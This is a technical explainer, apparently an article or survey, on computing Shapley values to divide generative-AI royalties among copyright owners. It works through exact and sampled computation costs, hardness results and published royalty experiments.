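# Shapley values for crediting copyright owners in generative AI: what exact and approximate computation costs

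## How the Shapley value divides credit, and why exact computation is exponential

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a gain among the participants who produced it together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. Around 2019, machine-learning researchers began using it to value training data, and more recently some have proposed using it to pay the copyright owners whose work goes into generative AI models.

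A developer trains a generative model on the work of many copyright owners and wants to share with them some of the money that users pay for its outputs. A streaming service can divide its revenue by counting plays, because each play belongs to a known track. A generated picture has no such link to any one training picture, because training blends all the sources into a single set of parameters. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes comparing how well the model would have done if it had been trained on the work of different subsets of the owners. Each owner's pay then depends on the difference that their work makes across all such comparisons.

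An owner is a person or body whose training data receives credit as one unit, such as a painter with all their paintings or a songwriter with a whole catalogue. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a paper on paying musicians, uses the same unit because catalogues already group songs by payee. The choice of unit greatly affects how much computation an exact calculation needs, because that amount grows exponentially with the number of units.

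### The formula

The owners are numbered 1 to $n$, and $N$ is the full set. A coalition $S$ is any subset of the owners, including the empty set and $N$ itself. The utility $v(S)$ measures how well a model trained on that coalition's data performs the task for which owners receive credit. For a classifier, it might be accuracy on test data. For a generative model, Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the output the user paid for. For convenience, we measure utility relative to the model the developer has without any of the owners' data, so that $v(\emptyset)=0$.

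When owner $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the utility changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. This is the owner's marginal contribution to $S$, and it usually depends on who is already there: a second archive of the same newspaper adds less than the first. The Shapley value deals with this dependence by averaging. Let the owners join one at a time, in some order $\pi$, and write $P_i^\pi$ for those who come before $i$. Then

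$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, give this ordering form alongside an equivalent one that runs over coalitions:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

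The fraction is the share of all orders in which the owners arriving before $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, and the owners after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The weights of all coalitions of any one size add up to $1/n$. An owner's contribution to the empty coalition therefore counts as much as their average contribution to all coalitions of size $n/2$, of which there may be thousands.

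### Three owners, two of them near-duplicates

Take three owners. A and B hold almost the same material, and C holds something different. Suppose that the developer has trained a model for every coalition and found these utilities:

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

A and B are each worth 6 alone but only 7 together, because B's data repeats most of A's. The six orders of joining give the following marginal contributions.

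| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The subset form gives the same result. A's weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 each for joining B alone or C alone, and 1/3 for joining both, so $\phi_A = 6/3 + 1/6 + 6/6 + 1/3 = 3.5$.

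The leave-one-out score, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, measures how far the utility falls when owner $i$ is removed from the full set. It takes much less computation than the Shapley value, since scoring all $n$ owners requires only $n+1$ evaluations. In the example, the scores are 9 − 8 = 1 for A, 1 for B and 9 − 7 = 2 for C. If the developer divided a dollar in proportion to these scores, C would get 50 cents and A and B would get 25 cents each. In proportion to the Shapley values, A and B would get about 39 cents each and C about 22.

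The gap arises because a leave-one-out score measures only what an owner adds when arriving last, while the Shapley value averages over all orders of arrival. An owner with a near-duplicate adds least when arriving last, because the duplicate is already there. Without A, the model still has B's version of the same material. Removing both A and B would lower the utility from 9 to 2, a loss of 7, but their leave-one-out scores add up to only 2. In the Shapley average, A and B each add 6 in the half of the orders where they arrive before the other, and 1 in the other half.

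Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case of this problem with leave-one-out scores. If A and B held exactly the same data, both scores would be zero and neither would earn anything, however much the model relied on that data. They add that everyone's scores may shrink towards zero when there are many sources, because removing almost any one of them would make little difference to the model. Duplicates are common in large training datasets, so this defect matters in practice and is the main argument for doing the extra computation that the full average requires.

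### The axioms, and what they leave open

The formal case for the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, state for training data. In plain words:

- Efficiency: the owners' values add up to $v(N)$, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two owners who would add the same amount to every coalition have the same value.
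- Dummy player: an owner who adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition has the value $c$. An owner who never adds anything has the value zero.
- Linearity: if one utility is a weighted sum of two others, each owner's value is the same weighted sum of their two values.

The example needs only three of these. C adds 2 to every coalition, so C's value is 2. A and B are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 7 equally.

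Linearity completes the general argument. Any utility function can be split uniquely into terms that each belong to a single group of owners and take effect only when the whole group is present. The example has four such terms: 6 for A, 6 for B, 2 for C, and −5 for the overlap between A and B. With everyone present, the total is 6 + 6 + 2 − 5 = 9. The other axioms determine how each term is divided. Owners outside the group get nothing, and those inside share the amount equally. By linearity, each owner's credit is the sum of these shares, so A gets its own 6 less half of the overlap, or 3.5.

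The axioms don't by themselves show that a payment is fair, because they determine the division only after someone has chosen $v$, and they don't determine which $v$ to choose. A different measure of model performance would produce different values, also unique. Symmetry also ignores how the works came about. If B had copied A's work, the values would still be 3.5 and 3.5, although A's value would be 6 without B in the data.

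Wang and colleagues doubt that the efficiency axiom, which requires the values to add up to $v(N)$, is meaningful in their scheme, because $v$ is a log-probability rather than an amount of money and they use the values only as ratios. They suggest that semivalues, a wider family of averages that need not satisfy this axiom, might also work, but they do not yet have a set of axioms that would single out one semivalue for royalties. This concession seems fair, and it weakens the claim that the Shapley value is the one correct basis for payment, but it does not affect the case against leave-one-out scores.

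### Why every coalition matters

Exact values can be computed from the $2^n$ coalition utilities without a separate computation for each of the $n!$ orders, because the same coalitions recur across orders. In the example, the six orders contain 18 marginal contributions, but all of these are differences between the same eight utilities. Each order passes through $n+1$ of the $2^n$ coalitions, so a table of all their utilities covers every order. The same table also works for every owner. One owner's value involves $2^{n-1}$ marginal contributions, which together use all $2^n$ utilities, so the other owners' values require only arithmetic on the same utilities. With 20 owners, this takes about ten million subtractions, which a laptop can do in moments.

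The utilities themselves are another matter. The last column below supposes that each takes one hour to find, on one machine.

| Owners | Coalitions ($2^n$) | Orders ($n!$) | Time at one hour per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 16 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 43 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 120 years |
| 258 | 4.6 × 10⁷⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁵¹¹ | 5 × 10⁷³ years |

The developer already has the models for the first and last coalitions, which are the base model and the deployed one. The others can be trained independently, so a developer with the budget for a thousand machines could finish the case of 20 owners in about six weeks. No budget would be enough for 258 owners, because each new owner doubles the work. Even if training became a thousand times cheaper, the same money would cover only ten more owners. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful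 of owners, each with enough data to make a clear difference to the model.

No method can compute the exact values from fewer evaluations if $v$ is a black box, which can be evaluated for any coalition but about which nothing else is known. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues point out in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* that a small change in the utility of any single coalition alters every player's Shapley value. This happens because the formula gives $v(S)$ a positive weight in the value of each member of $S$ and a negative weight in the value of each outsider. In the example, raising the utility of the coalition A, C from 8 to 8.6 raises the values of A and C by 0.1 each and lowers B's by 0.2.

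A method that skips even one coalition cannot compute the Shapley value exactly for every game. Many games agree on all the coalitions it evaluated and differ only on the one it skipped. These games have different Shapley values, but the method cannot distinguish them. Liben-Nowell and colleagues contrast the Shapley value with a less demanding rule, the kernel, which is based on players' threats to leave. In games where joining a coalition becomes more attractive as it grows, only about $n^2$ coalitions matter to the kernel at any one time.

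### What the hardness theorem adds

Papers on data valuation often give "#P-hardness" as another reason for the cost of computing the exact Shapley value. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) attributes the hardness to the need to evaluate all coalitions, and *ZK-Value* (2026) derives it from enumerating $2^{n-1}$ of them. Both papers conflate #P-hardness with the need to evaluate exponentially many coalitions, but these two facts have separate proofs and apply to different situations.

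The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of problems that ask for the number of solutions to a puzzle, where any proposed solution is easy to check. A #P-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all the others. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, proved that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete for weighted majority games. In such a game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if it holds more than half of them and 0 otherwise. The $n$ vote counts fully specify this $v$, and evaluating it for a coalition takes one sum.

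The proof turns a counting problem into a weighted vote. For example, the problem might be to count the subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4} that add up to 5, half of the total. Four players get these numbers as votes and a fifth player gets one vote, so there are 11 votes and 6 are needed to win. The fifth player changes the result only by joining a coalition with exactly 5 votes, and each such coalition is one of the subsets being counted. There are two, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and each adds 2!·2!/5! = 1/30 to the fifth player's Shapley value, which is therefore 1/15. Anyone who can compute that value can multiply it by 30 to get the number of subsets. Deng and Papadimitriou use versions of the problem in which all the subsets being counted have the same size, so the conversion factor is always known.

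So even a short and fully public description of $v$ does not, in general, make exact values easy to compute. The theorem does not establish how many steps the computation takes. Liben-Nowell and colleagues cite an algorithm for weighted majority games that is fast when the votes are small whole numbers. #P-completeness by itself does not prove that a problem takes exponential time, as results from October 2026 illustrate. Counting the solutions of 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, is also #P-complete. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, found by an AI model, that counts them in time that grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables $n$. OpenAI had announced a similar result, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed both in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He noted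 that OpenAI's algorithm brings nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem used in Deng and Papadimitriou's proof, so weighted majority games have become no easier.

None of this reduces the number of models to train. The black-box argument rests on missing information, so it holds whether or not P equals NP, as Liben-Nowell and colleagues say of their own lower bounds. A developer's training code is an explicit program, so a method could in principle exploit its inner workings and escape the black-box bound. The #P-hardness result is a reason to doubt that this would help for every $v$, though it may well help for a particular one.

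### When structure in the utility removes the problem

The Shapley value is simplest to compute when the utility is additive, meaning each owner adds a fixed amount regardless of who else is present. Every owner is then a dummy player, so by the dummy axiom its Shapley value is that fixed amount, and $n$ evaluations are enough. Overlapping data makes the utility non-additive. In the example, A and B together are worth 7, but they would be worth 12 if the utility were additive.

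Shapley values take fewer models to compute when owners interact only in pairs. Deng and Papadimitriou study a game of this kind in which the players are cities and each pair's value is the income from the road between them. They show that each city's Shapley value is half the income from the roads that meet there. The three-owner example has the same form, with an extra amount for each owner alone and a single "road" of −5 between A and B. For 20 owners who interact only in pairs, the 20 single-owner models and 190 two-owner models would determine all the Shapley values, instead of the roughly one million models needed to cover every subset. For 258 owners, the total would be 33,411 models, which is still a large number of training runs. This method requires knowing beforehand that groups of three or more owners add no further interactions, which nobody has proved for a neural network.

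Nearest-neighbour models are the best-known case in machine learning where exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. They predict from the $K$ stored training points closest to the query. A new point can change the prediction only by becoming one of those $K$, so a great many coalitions give the same answer and a formula can handle them together. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) recounts that computing the exact values of all $m$ training points this way takes time proportional to $m\log m$. The paper extends the idea to models that predict a weighted average of the neighbours, by grouping coalitions whose neighbours have the same total weight. With $K=5$, its algorithm values 100,000 synthetic points in 8.5 seconds per query.

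The same paper shows that this advantage is easily lost. Lyu and Peng's fast algorithm uses squared error. With absolute error, and with $K$ growing with the number of points, computing exact values is #P-hard again, even for an unweighted model. For copyright, a further difficulty is that a nearest-neighbour formula gives exact values for a nearest-neighbour model, but the user paid for the output of a generative model. Whether credit carries over from one to the other has to be tested by experiment, even when the nearest-neighbour values are exact.

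### The cost of a single evaluation

For a generative model, then, the developer is left with something close to a black box, and each coalition brings a bill of its own. Jia and colleagues write the utility as $v(S)=U_m(A(S))$, where $A$ is the learning algorithm that turns data into a model and $U_m$ is the measure that scores the model. Training is typically the larger part. But one trained model can score any number of outputs, so the exact values for $M$ outputs cost

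$$2^n\left(c_{\text{train}}+M\,c_{\text{score}}\right).$$

Wang and colleagues' picture experiments show what goes into the two terms. Training an image generator from scratch for each coalition would have taken too much computation, so they fine-tuned an existing model, Stable Diffusion v1-4, with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. To score a picture, they ran the model's denoising process on 20 random samples of noise and averaged the probability densities it assigned to the picture at the last step.

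That takes little computation for a few test images. For a commercial service with a million outputs a day, even four owners would mean 16 million scorings daily, and scoring would overtake training as the main expense. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring a random sample of the transactions and scaling up the average shares. The estimate is unbiased if an output's price is independent of how its credit is divided, as it is when every output has the same price.

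Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Wang and colleagues therefore define the utility as an average over runs. If each coalition's model is trained only once, the Shapley formula can still be computed exactly, but its inputs are noisy. Wang and colleagues expect this noise to matter little when each owner supplies a whole body of work, but they warn that the shares of very small sources could be mostly noise.

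### What it means to be approximately right

Since exact values are out of reach for more than a couple of dozen owners, most of the literature estimates them from a sample of coalitions and states its guarantees in a standard form. An estimate $\hat\phi=(\hat\phi_1,\dots,\hat\phi_n)$ is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-approximation if

$$\Pr\left[\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}\le\varepsilon\right]\ge 1-\delta .$$

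The square root is the Euclidean length of the list of errors, and the probability is over the method's random choices. Suppose a method returns 3.2, 3.9 and 1.9 for the three owners in the example. The errors are −0.3, 0.4 and −0.1, so the list has length about 0.51. This run would meet a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.6$ but not one of 0.5. With $\delta=0.05$, the probability that a run misses the tolerance can be at most one in twenty.

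The error is absolute, in the units of $v$, which makes the guarantee attainable. Liben-Nowell and colleagues show that guaranteeing an error within a percentage of each player's value can be infeasible. They construct games in which a player's value is either zero or slightly above it, depending on the utility of one coalition among a huge number. With 20 owners, there would be 92,378 coalitions to check, and the value at stake would be about one two-millionth of the total. An absolute tolerance lets the method report that value as zero, an error too small to matter to any owner.

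The same leniency becomes a problem when there are many owners, all with small values. If a total utility of 9 is divided among 258 owners, the average value is 0.035. A total error of 0.5, which was tolerable for three owners, then allows a typical error of 0.031 per owner, nearly as large as the average value. The definition also allows most of the error to fall on a single owner.

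## Exact shares for four painters, four brands and five text collections

With four or five owners, a developer can train a model for every coalition and compute exact shares. Wang and colleagues tested their royalty scheme at this scale, on paintings, brand logos and text. These experiments are the easiest case for exact shares, but problems remain, and several of them are unrelated to the amount of computation required.

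### From log-probability to royalty share

The scheme starts from one output $x$, such as a picture that a user has paid for. Let $p_S(x\mid Q)$ be the probability (for pictures, the probability density) that a model trained on coalition $S$'s data would produce $x$ in response to the user's request $Q$. The utility of the coalition is

$$v(S;x)=\log\frac{p_S(x\mid Q)}{p_\emptyset(x\mid Q)}.$$

The denominator comes from a baseline model trained without any of the owners' data, for example only on public-domain works. Dividing by it subtracts the same constant from every coalition's utility, so it does not change the marginal contributions or the Shapley values.

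With base-2 logarithms, utility is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the probability of the output. If the utilities in the three-owner example are in bits, the full model, with a utility of 9, is $2^9=512$ times as likely as the baseline to produce the picture. A's data alone makes the picture 64 times as likely. C's data multiplies the probability by four whichever other owners' data is included, so its contribution is always $\log_2 4=2$ bits.

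Wang and colleagues choose the logarithm because many generative models learn by maximising the likelihood of their training data. That is a good statistical reason, but the choice also changes how the royalty is divided. If the utility were the probability itself, as a multiple of the baseline's, C would add 3 to the empty coalition (from 1 to 4) and 384 to A and B together (from 128 to 512). C's share would rise from 22% to 38%, while A's and B's would each fall from 39% to 31%.

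An owner's Shapley royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the owners' values, with negative values set to zero:

$$r_i(x)=\frac{\max(\phi_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(\phi_j,0)}.$$

If no value is negative, the denominator is $v(N)$, by the efficiency axiom. A value is negative when an owner's data makes the output less likely on average. Suppose three owners had values of 6, 4 and −1, which add up to 9. Dividing each value by 9 would give them 67%, 44% and −11% of the royalty, so the third owner would owe money for having supplied data. Setting the −1 to zero makes the denominator 10 and the shares 60%, 40% and 0%. The developer divides a fraction $\beta$ of the revenue according to these shares and keeps the rest.

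### Sixteen coalitions for pictures, thirty-two for text

| Experiment | Owners | Starting model | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Rembrandt | Stable Diffusion v1-4, fine-tuned on other artists | 16 |
| Logos | Google, Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone | Stable Diffusion v1-4, fine-tuned on other brands | 16 |
| Text | PubMed Abstracts, PubMed Central, Wikipedia, GitHub, EuroParl | Pythia 410M, trained on general web text | 32 |

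The starting model is used for the empty coalition, so computing exact shares takes 15 rounds of fine-tuning for each set of pictures and 31 for the text. The five text collections are parts of the Pile, a large public dataset for training language models.

These owners are stand-ins for actual copyright owners. Of the four painters, only Picasso is recent enough for much of his work to be in copyright, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has many contributors.

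A more serious limitation is that the baseline in the picture experiments could probably already imitate Van Gogh and Monet to some degree. Wang and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1-4 on WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 artworks, with the four painters left out. But Stable Diffusion v1-4 had already learned from LAION-2B-en, a huge set of captioned web images that almost certainly includes reproductions of both painters' work. The painters' Shapley values include only what further training on their work adds.

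The text baseline is cleaner because the team first trained Pythia 410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on Pile-CC, the Pile's general web crawl, before introducing the five collections. All of these models are small by current standards. Wang and colleagues last revised the paper in September 2024, and the economics index IDEAS lists it only as a working paper.

### Estimating a picture's likelihood

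A language model can compute the log-probability of a text in one pass, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each successive word or word fragment. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, can't compute a picture's probability this directly. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in a series of steps. Countless different paths could lead to the same picture, and the picture's probability is an average over all of them.

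Write $x_1$ for the nearly finished picture just before the last step. In that step, the model draws the final picture from a narrow bell curve, centred on a mean that it computes from $x_1$. Since the earlier path no longer matters at this point,

$$p_S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\left[p_S(x\mid x_1)\right].$$

Wang and colleagues estimate this average with 20 noise samples. Each sample gives one $x_1$, and so one density for the picture $x$.

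Twenty is a small number for this purpose. The mean density is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because taking logarithms magnifies underestimates more than overestimates. If the size of this error differs between coalitions, it doesn't cancel in the marginal contributions.

The density of a bell curve also falls very steeply with distance when a picture consists of thousands of numbers, so the run that lands nearest to $x$ usually accounts for almost the entire mean. The estimated utility then depends mainly on the squared distance between $x$ and the closest of 20 pictures from the coalition's model. As a result, the royalty share behaves rather like a similarity score.

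Each image result in the main experiments is an average over 20 outputs, which reduces the noise. Shares computed for a user's single picture would not be averaged this way, so they would be less reliable than the published ones.

### What the experiments found

For both original and model-generated paintings and logos, the largest share went to the painter or brand whose work the picture most resembled. When the prompt asked for a combination of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the scheme credited the painters whose styles went into the result. Wang and colleagues also tested degrees of resemblance on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled photographs. For pictures of aquarium fish, the aquarium fish training group got the largest share, followed by the groups for other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture.

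The text results are more informative because two of the collections overlap. One test passage came from a PubMed abstract about how the spine moves during treadmill walking. PubMed Abstracts had the highest Shapley value, and PubMed Central, which covers the same field, also scored highly. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and EuroParl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, had a negative one.

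For a Swedish speech from EuroParl, however, EuroParl's value was high and the others were close to zero. For text from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site with a lot of code, GitHub had the highest value. Another test replaced EuroParl with an owner who held equal amounts of EuroParl, legal texts and a medical collection. This owner's value for the treadmill passage was much higher than EuroParl's had been.

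All these tests check whether the expected owner gets the largest share. They can't show whether a share of 60% should have been 45%, since nobody has an independent measure of the correct shares. A simple similarity score might well have ranked Van Gogh first for an imitation Van Gogh too, and Wang and colleagues report no experiment that compares their shares with those from a method that needs less computation. They prefer the Shapley value to leave-one-out scores because of the argument about duplicates.

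Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, reran the logo experiment with 30 images for each of the same four brands. They found that Google and Sprite could raise their shares substantially by splitting their images between two nominal owners. Their alternative method builds each brand's value from its individual images. One sample for that method, including fine-tuning and scoring, took nearly 30 hours on their hardware, so they used only two samples.

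### One set of models for many outputs

A developer can use the same 16 models to score every later picture, without training them again for each one. Adding a fifth painter would require 16 more models, but the first 16 would remain valid. A new starting model would make the whole set obsolete, so a developer who replaces the starting model every few months would have to train a full set each time.

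Reuse also does not slow the growth in the number of models as owners join. *Content ARCs* (2025), a proposal for licensing creative work to AI developers, objects that Shapley-based attribution does not scale to billions of data items. The objection is sound if every item is a separate player. The royalty scheme avoids this problem only where a few large owners hold most of the data.

The scoring computation has to be repeated for each picture scored. Generating a picture takes one denoising run, while scoring it takes 20 runs on each of 16 models, or 320 in all. Scoring even one picture in a thousand would add about a third to the computation the service uses to generate pictures.

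The 20 runs depend on the prompt and not on the picture, so several pictures from the same prompt could reuse them, although they would then share the same sampling errors. Scoring text takes much less work because it needs only 32 passes over the passage and no noise samples.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) also separates training from scoring, and it reduces the amount of training. It applies to alignment, the stage that adjusts a language model to human preferences. The method trains one model per source, then reconstructs each coalition's scores by adding up the changes in log-probability that its sources produced individually. Five sources would need five training runs instead of 31, although all 32 coalitions would still need scoring.

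This shortcut cannot be applied directly to royalties. The reconstructed scores are not proper log-probabilities, because the corresponding probabilities need not add up to one. The method therefore requires a utility that does not change when the scores of all responses to a prompt shift by the same constant, and the log-probability of a single output does change. Without a correction, A and B in the three-owner example would together be worth 6 + 6 = 12 instead of 7, and the calculation would ignore their overlap.

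### Scoring a sample of the transactions

Scoring only a sample of the day's transactions, as Wang and colleagues propose, limits the recurring cost. If $q$ is the price of an output, the developer owes owner $i$ an average of $\mathbb{E}[q\,r_i]$ per output (before applying $\beta$). The plan relies on the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,r_i]\approx\mathbb{E}[q]\;\mathbb{E}[r_i],$$

which is exact if price and share are independent.

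The plan can pay owners very inaccurately when prices vary. Suppose a service sells 900 small pictures at one cent each and 100 large ones at 50 cents each, for an income of 59 dollars. One owner's share is 10% on the small pictures and 60% on the large ones, so the owner should receive 30.90 dollars. The owner's average share is 15%, so the plan would pay only 8.85 dollars. Subscriptions can cause the same problem less visibly, because under a flat monthly fee a light user pays more per output than a heavy one. The developer can fix this by averaging the product of price and share over the sampled outputs, instead of the share alone.

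Sampling also adds random error, which matters most to owners with small shares. With 10,000 sampled outputs, the standard error of an average share is at most half a percentage point. For an owner whose true average is 0.1%, it can reach 0.03 percentage points, about a third of the share.

### When a ratio hides a small total

Wang and colleagues also generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, neither of which was among the four owners. The shares were nearly equal, which they take as a good sign because no owner receives a disproportionate amount. But Google, Sprite, Starbucks and Vodafone would each collect about a quarter of the data payment for a Coca-Cola logo, just as if each had contributed heavily to it. The Shapley values here are probably all close to zero, but dividing them by their sum hides this.

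The shares for a single picture may not be equal. If the four values are small and mostly noise, one picture might give shares of 70%, 30%, 0% and 0% and the next quite different ones, while the average over 20 pictures is still near 25% each. If all four values were negative, the formula would divide zero by zero and give no shares.

In the text experiment on simple algebra problems from a DeepMind collection, every owner had a very low or negative value except Wikipedia, which contains a good deal of mathematics. Wikipedia would therefore receive most or all of the royalty, even if its value was small.

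Setting negative values to zero also biases royalties toward owners whose data helps some outputs and hurts others. EuroParl's value for the medical passage is negative, plausibly because training on multilingual parliamentary speeches pulls the model away from English medical prose, and it seems reasonable not to fine an owner for that. But suppose owner X has a value of 9 on every output, while owner Y has +1 on half of them and −1 on the other half. Y gets 10% of the royalty on the first half and nothing on the second, an average of 5%, although its data adds nothing on balance.

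These problems come from dividing the scores by their sum separately for each output. Any such division makes the efficiency axiom meaningless, since any set of positive scores adds up to 100% once divided by its sum. Linearity also no longer holds, as an example with two outputs shows.

| | X's value | Y's value | X's share | Y's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Output 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 75% |
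| Average of the two shares | | | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Values added before dividing | 8.1 | 0.3 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The average share gives both outputs equal weight, although the owners' data hardly affected the second. A developer could add up each owner's values over all the sampled outputs and compute the shares once from the totals. Outputs unrelated to any owner would then carry little weight, and chance positive and negative values would largely cancel before the cut-off at zero. But outputs with large log-ratios would dominate. A long text would usually count for more than a short one because it accumulates more bits, even if the users paid the same for both.

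### The developer as a player

The developer normally decides the fraction $\beta$ that goes to the owners, but Wang and colleagues suggest deriving it from the same theory. They add the developer to the game as an extra player whose permission every coalition needs. A coalition has the utility of its owners' data if it includes the developer, and zero otherwise.

In the three-owner example, the developer is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last. The developer's marginal contribution is always the whole utility of the owners who arrived earlier.

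| Developer arrives | Owners already present | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | none | 0 |
| Second | A, B or C | (6 + 6 + 2)/3 = 4.67 |
| Third | two of the three | (7 + 8 + 8)/3 = 7.67 |
| Last | A, B and C | 9 |
| Average | | 5.33 |

The developer's Shapley value is thus 5.33 out of 9, or 59%. A and B get 1.33 each and C gets 1.

Adding the developer to the game also raises C's share of the owners' money from 22% to 27%. If the developer paid the Shapley values from this new game directly, C would receive 11% of the revenue. If the developer used the new game only to set $\beta$ at 41% and then applied the ordinary royalty shares, C would receive 9%.

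In tests on a painting in Van Gogh's style and a logo in Sprite's style, the developer's share was far larger than any data owner's. This is largely a consequence of the developer's veto, though Wang and colleagues find it intuitive. If each owner adds a fixed amount to every coalition that includes the developer, the developer gets exactly half the total, and it gets more if the owners' data overlaps. With 258 owners of identical data, the developer would get nothing when it arrives first and everything otherwise, which averages more than 99%.

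The veto also depends on the assumption that nobody else could have used the data. *AME* (2026) drops this assumption. It treats the training data, the base model and the fine-tuning as separate players, and replaces a missing base model with a default such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the three owners could obtain half of every coalition's utility from a default model without the developer, the developer's value would fall from 5.33 to 2.67, and the owners would receive 6.33 of the 9.

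Both rules divide the proceeds of works that already exist. *Market Design for AI* (2026) instead models creators who decide how much effort to put into new work, in a market with a single AI firm. Even when the firm must get permission from every copyright owner, its market power leads creators to invest less than is best for society, and the shortfall is greatest for those whose work is most original. In such a market, the developer's cut affects how much good work will exist to train on, as well as who earns what from it.

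## Permutation sampling: Data Shapley and the cost of random orderings

With more than a couple of dozen owners, a developer cannot train a model for every coalition. But the Shapley value is an average over the orders in which owners can join, so the developer can estimate it from a random sample of those orders. This method is called permutation sampling. According to *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021), Mann and Shapley used random sampling to analyse the US electoral college as early as 1960.

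### The estimator, one order at a time

The developer goes through four steps:

1. Draw an order of the $n$ owners at random, with all $n!$ orders equally likely.
2. Start from the base model, add the owners' data one owner at a time, and evaluate the utility after each addition.
3. Record how much the utility changed when each owner joined.
4. Repeat this for $m$ independent orders and average each owner's recorded changes.

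Suppose the first draw in the three-owner example is A, B, C. The utility rises from 0 to 6, then 7, then 9, so A adds 6, B adds 1 and C adds 2. Based on this order alone, A would get 67% of the credit and B 11%, although they hold almost the same data. In the reverse order, C, B, A, the utility rises from 0 to 2, then 8, then 9. C again adds 2, but now B adds 6 and A adds 1. The averages over the two orders are 3.5 for A, 3.5 for B and 2 for C, which are the exact Shapley values.

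Within any single order, the contributions add up to $v(N)$, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. The estimates therefore satisfy the efficiency axiom however few orders the developer draws. They are also unbiased, meaning they are right on average over the random draws. A adds 6 in half of all orders and 1 in the other half, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 2.5, and the standard error of its estimate after $m$ independent orders is $2.5/\sqrt m$. The standard error is 0.25 after 100 orders and 0.125 after 400.

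### Why an order and its reverse can be enough

In the three-owner example, any order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values because the utility function has no terms for groups larger than a pair. As the first section explained, any utility function splits into terms that each belong to one group of owners and take effect when the last member of the group arrives. A single owner's term always goes to that owner. A pair's term goes to whichever of the two arrives later, and reversing the order switches who that is. Averaged over the two orders, each owner in the pair gets half of the term, which is also their share under the Shapley value.

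Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved this for any number of players in *Shapley Values*, after finding the claim without a proof in the manual of a popular software package. For 258 owners who interact only in pairs, the earlier plan required training 33,411 models, one for each owner and each pair of owners. Using one order and its reverse requires only 514 models, besides those for the empty and full coalitions, because it measures the sum of each owner's interactions without measuring each interaction separately.

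The shortcut fails when three or more owners interact. Suppose the full coalition in the example had a utility of 12 instead of 9, because the three archives together make possible something that no two of them do. The extra 3 is split equally among the owners, so the Shapley values are 4.5, 4.5 and 3. But C gets all of the extra 3 in the order A, B, C, and A gets all of it in the reverse order. Averaging the two orders gives 5, 3.5 and 3.5, and B gets none of the extra because B is in the middle both times.

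Mayer and Wüthrich show the same failure with five players, two of whom interact only with each other. One pair of orders gave exact values for those two. For the other three, it gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34 instead of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, though their sum was still correct.

A developer who doesn't know how the owners interact can still pair each random order with its reverse and average over many pairs. The estimate remains unbiased, and pairing reduces its error when owners add a lot early in an order and little late, as owners with overlapping data do. If two pairs give values that differ by more than the randomness of training can explain, some interactions involve at least three owners.

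### How many orders guarantee a given accuracy

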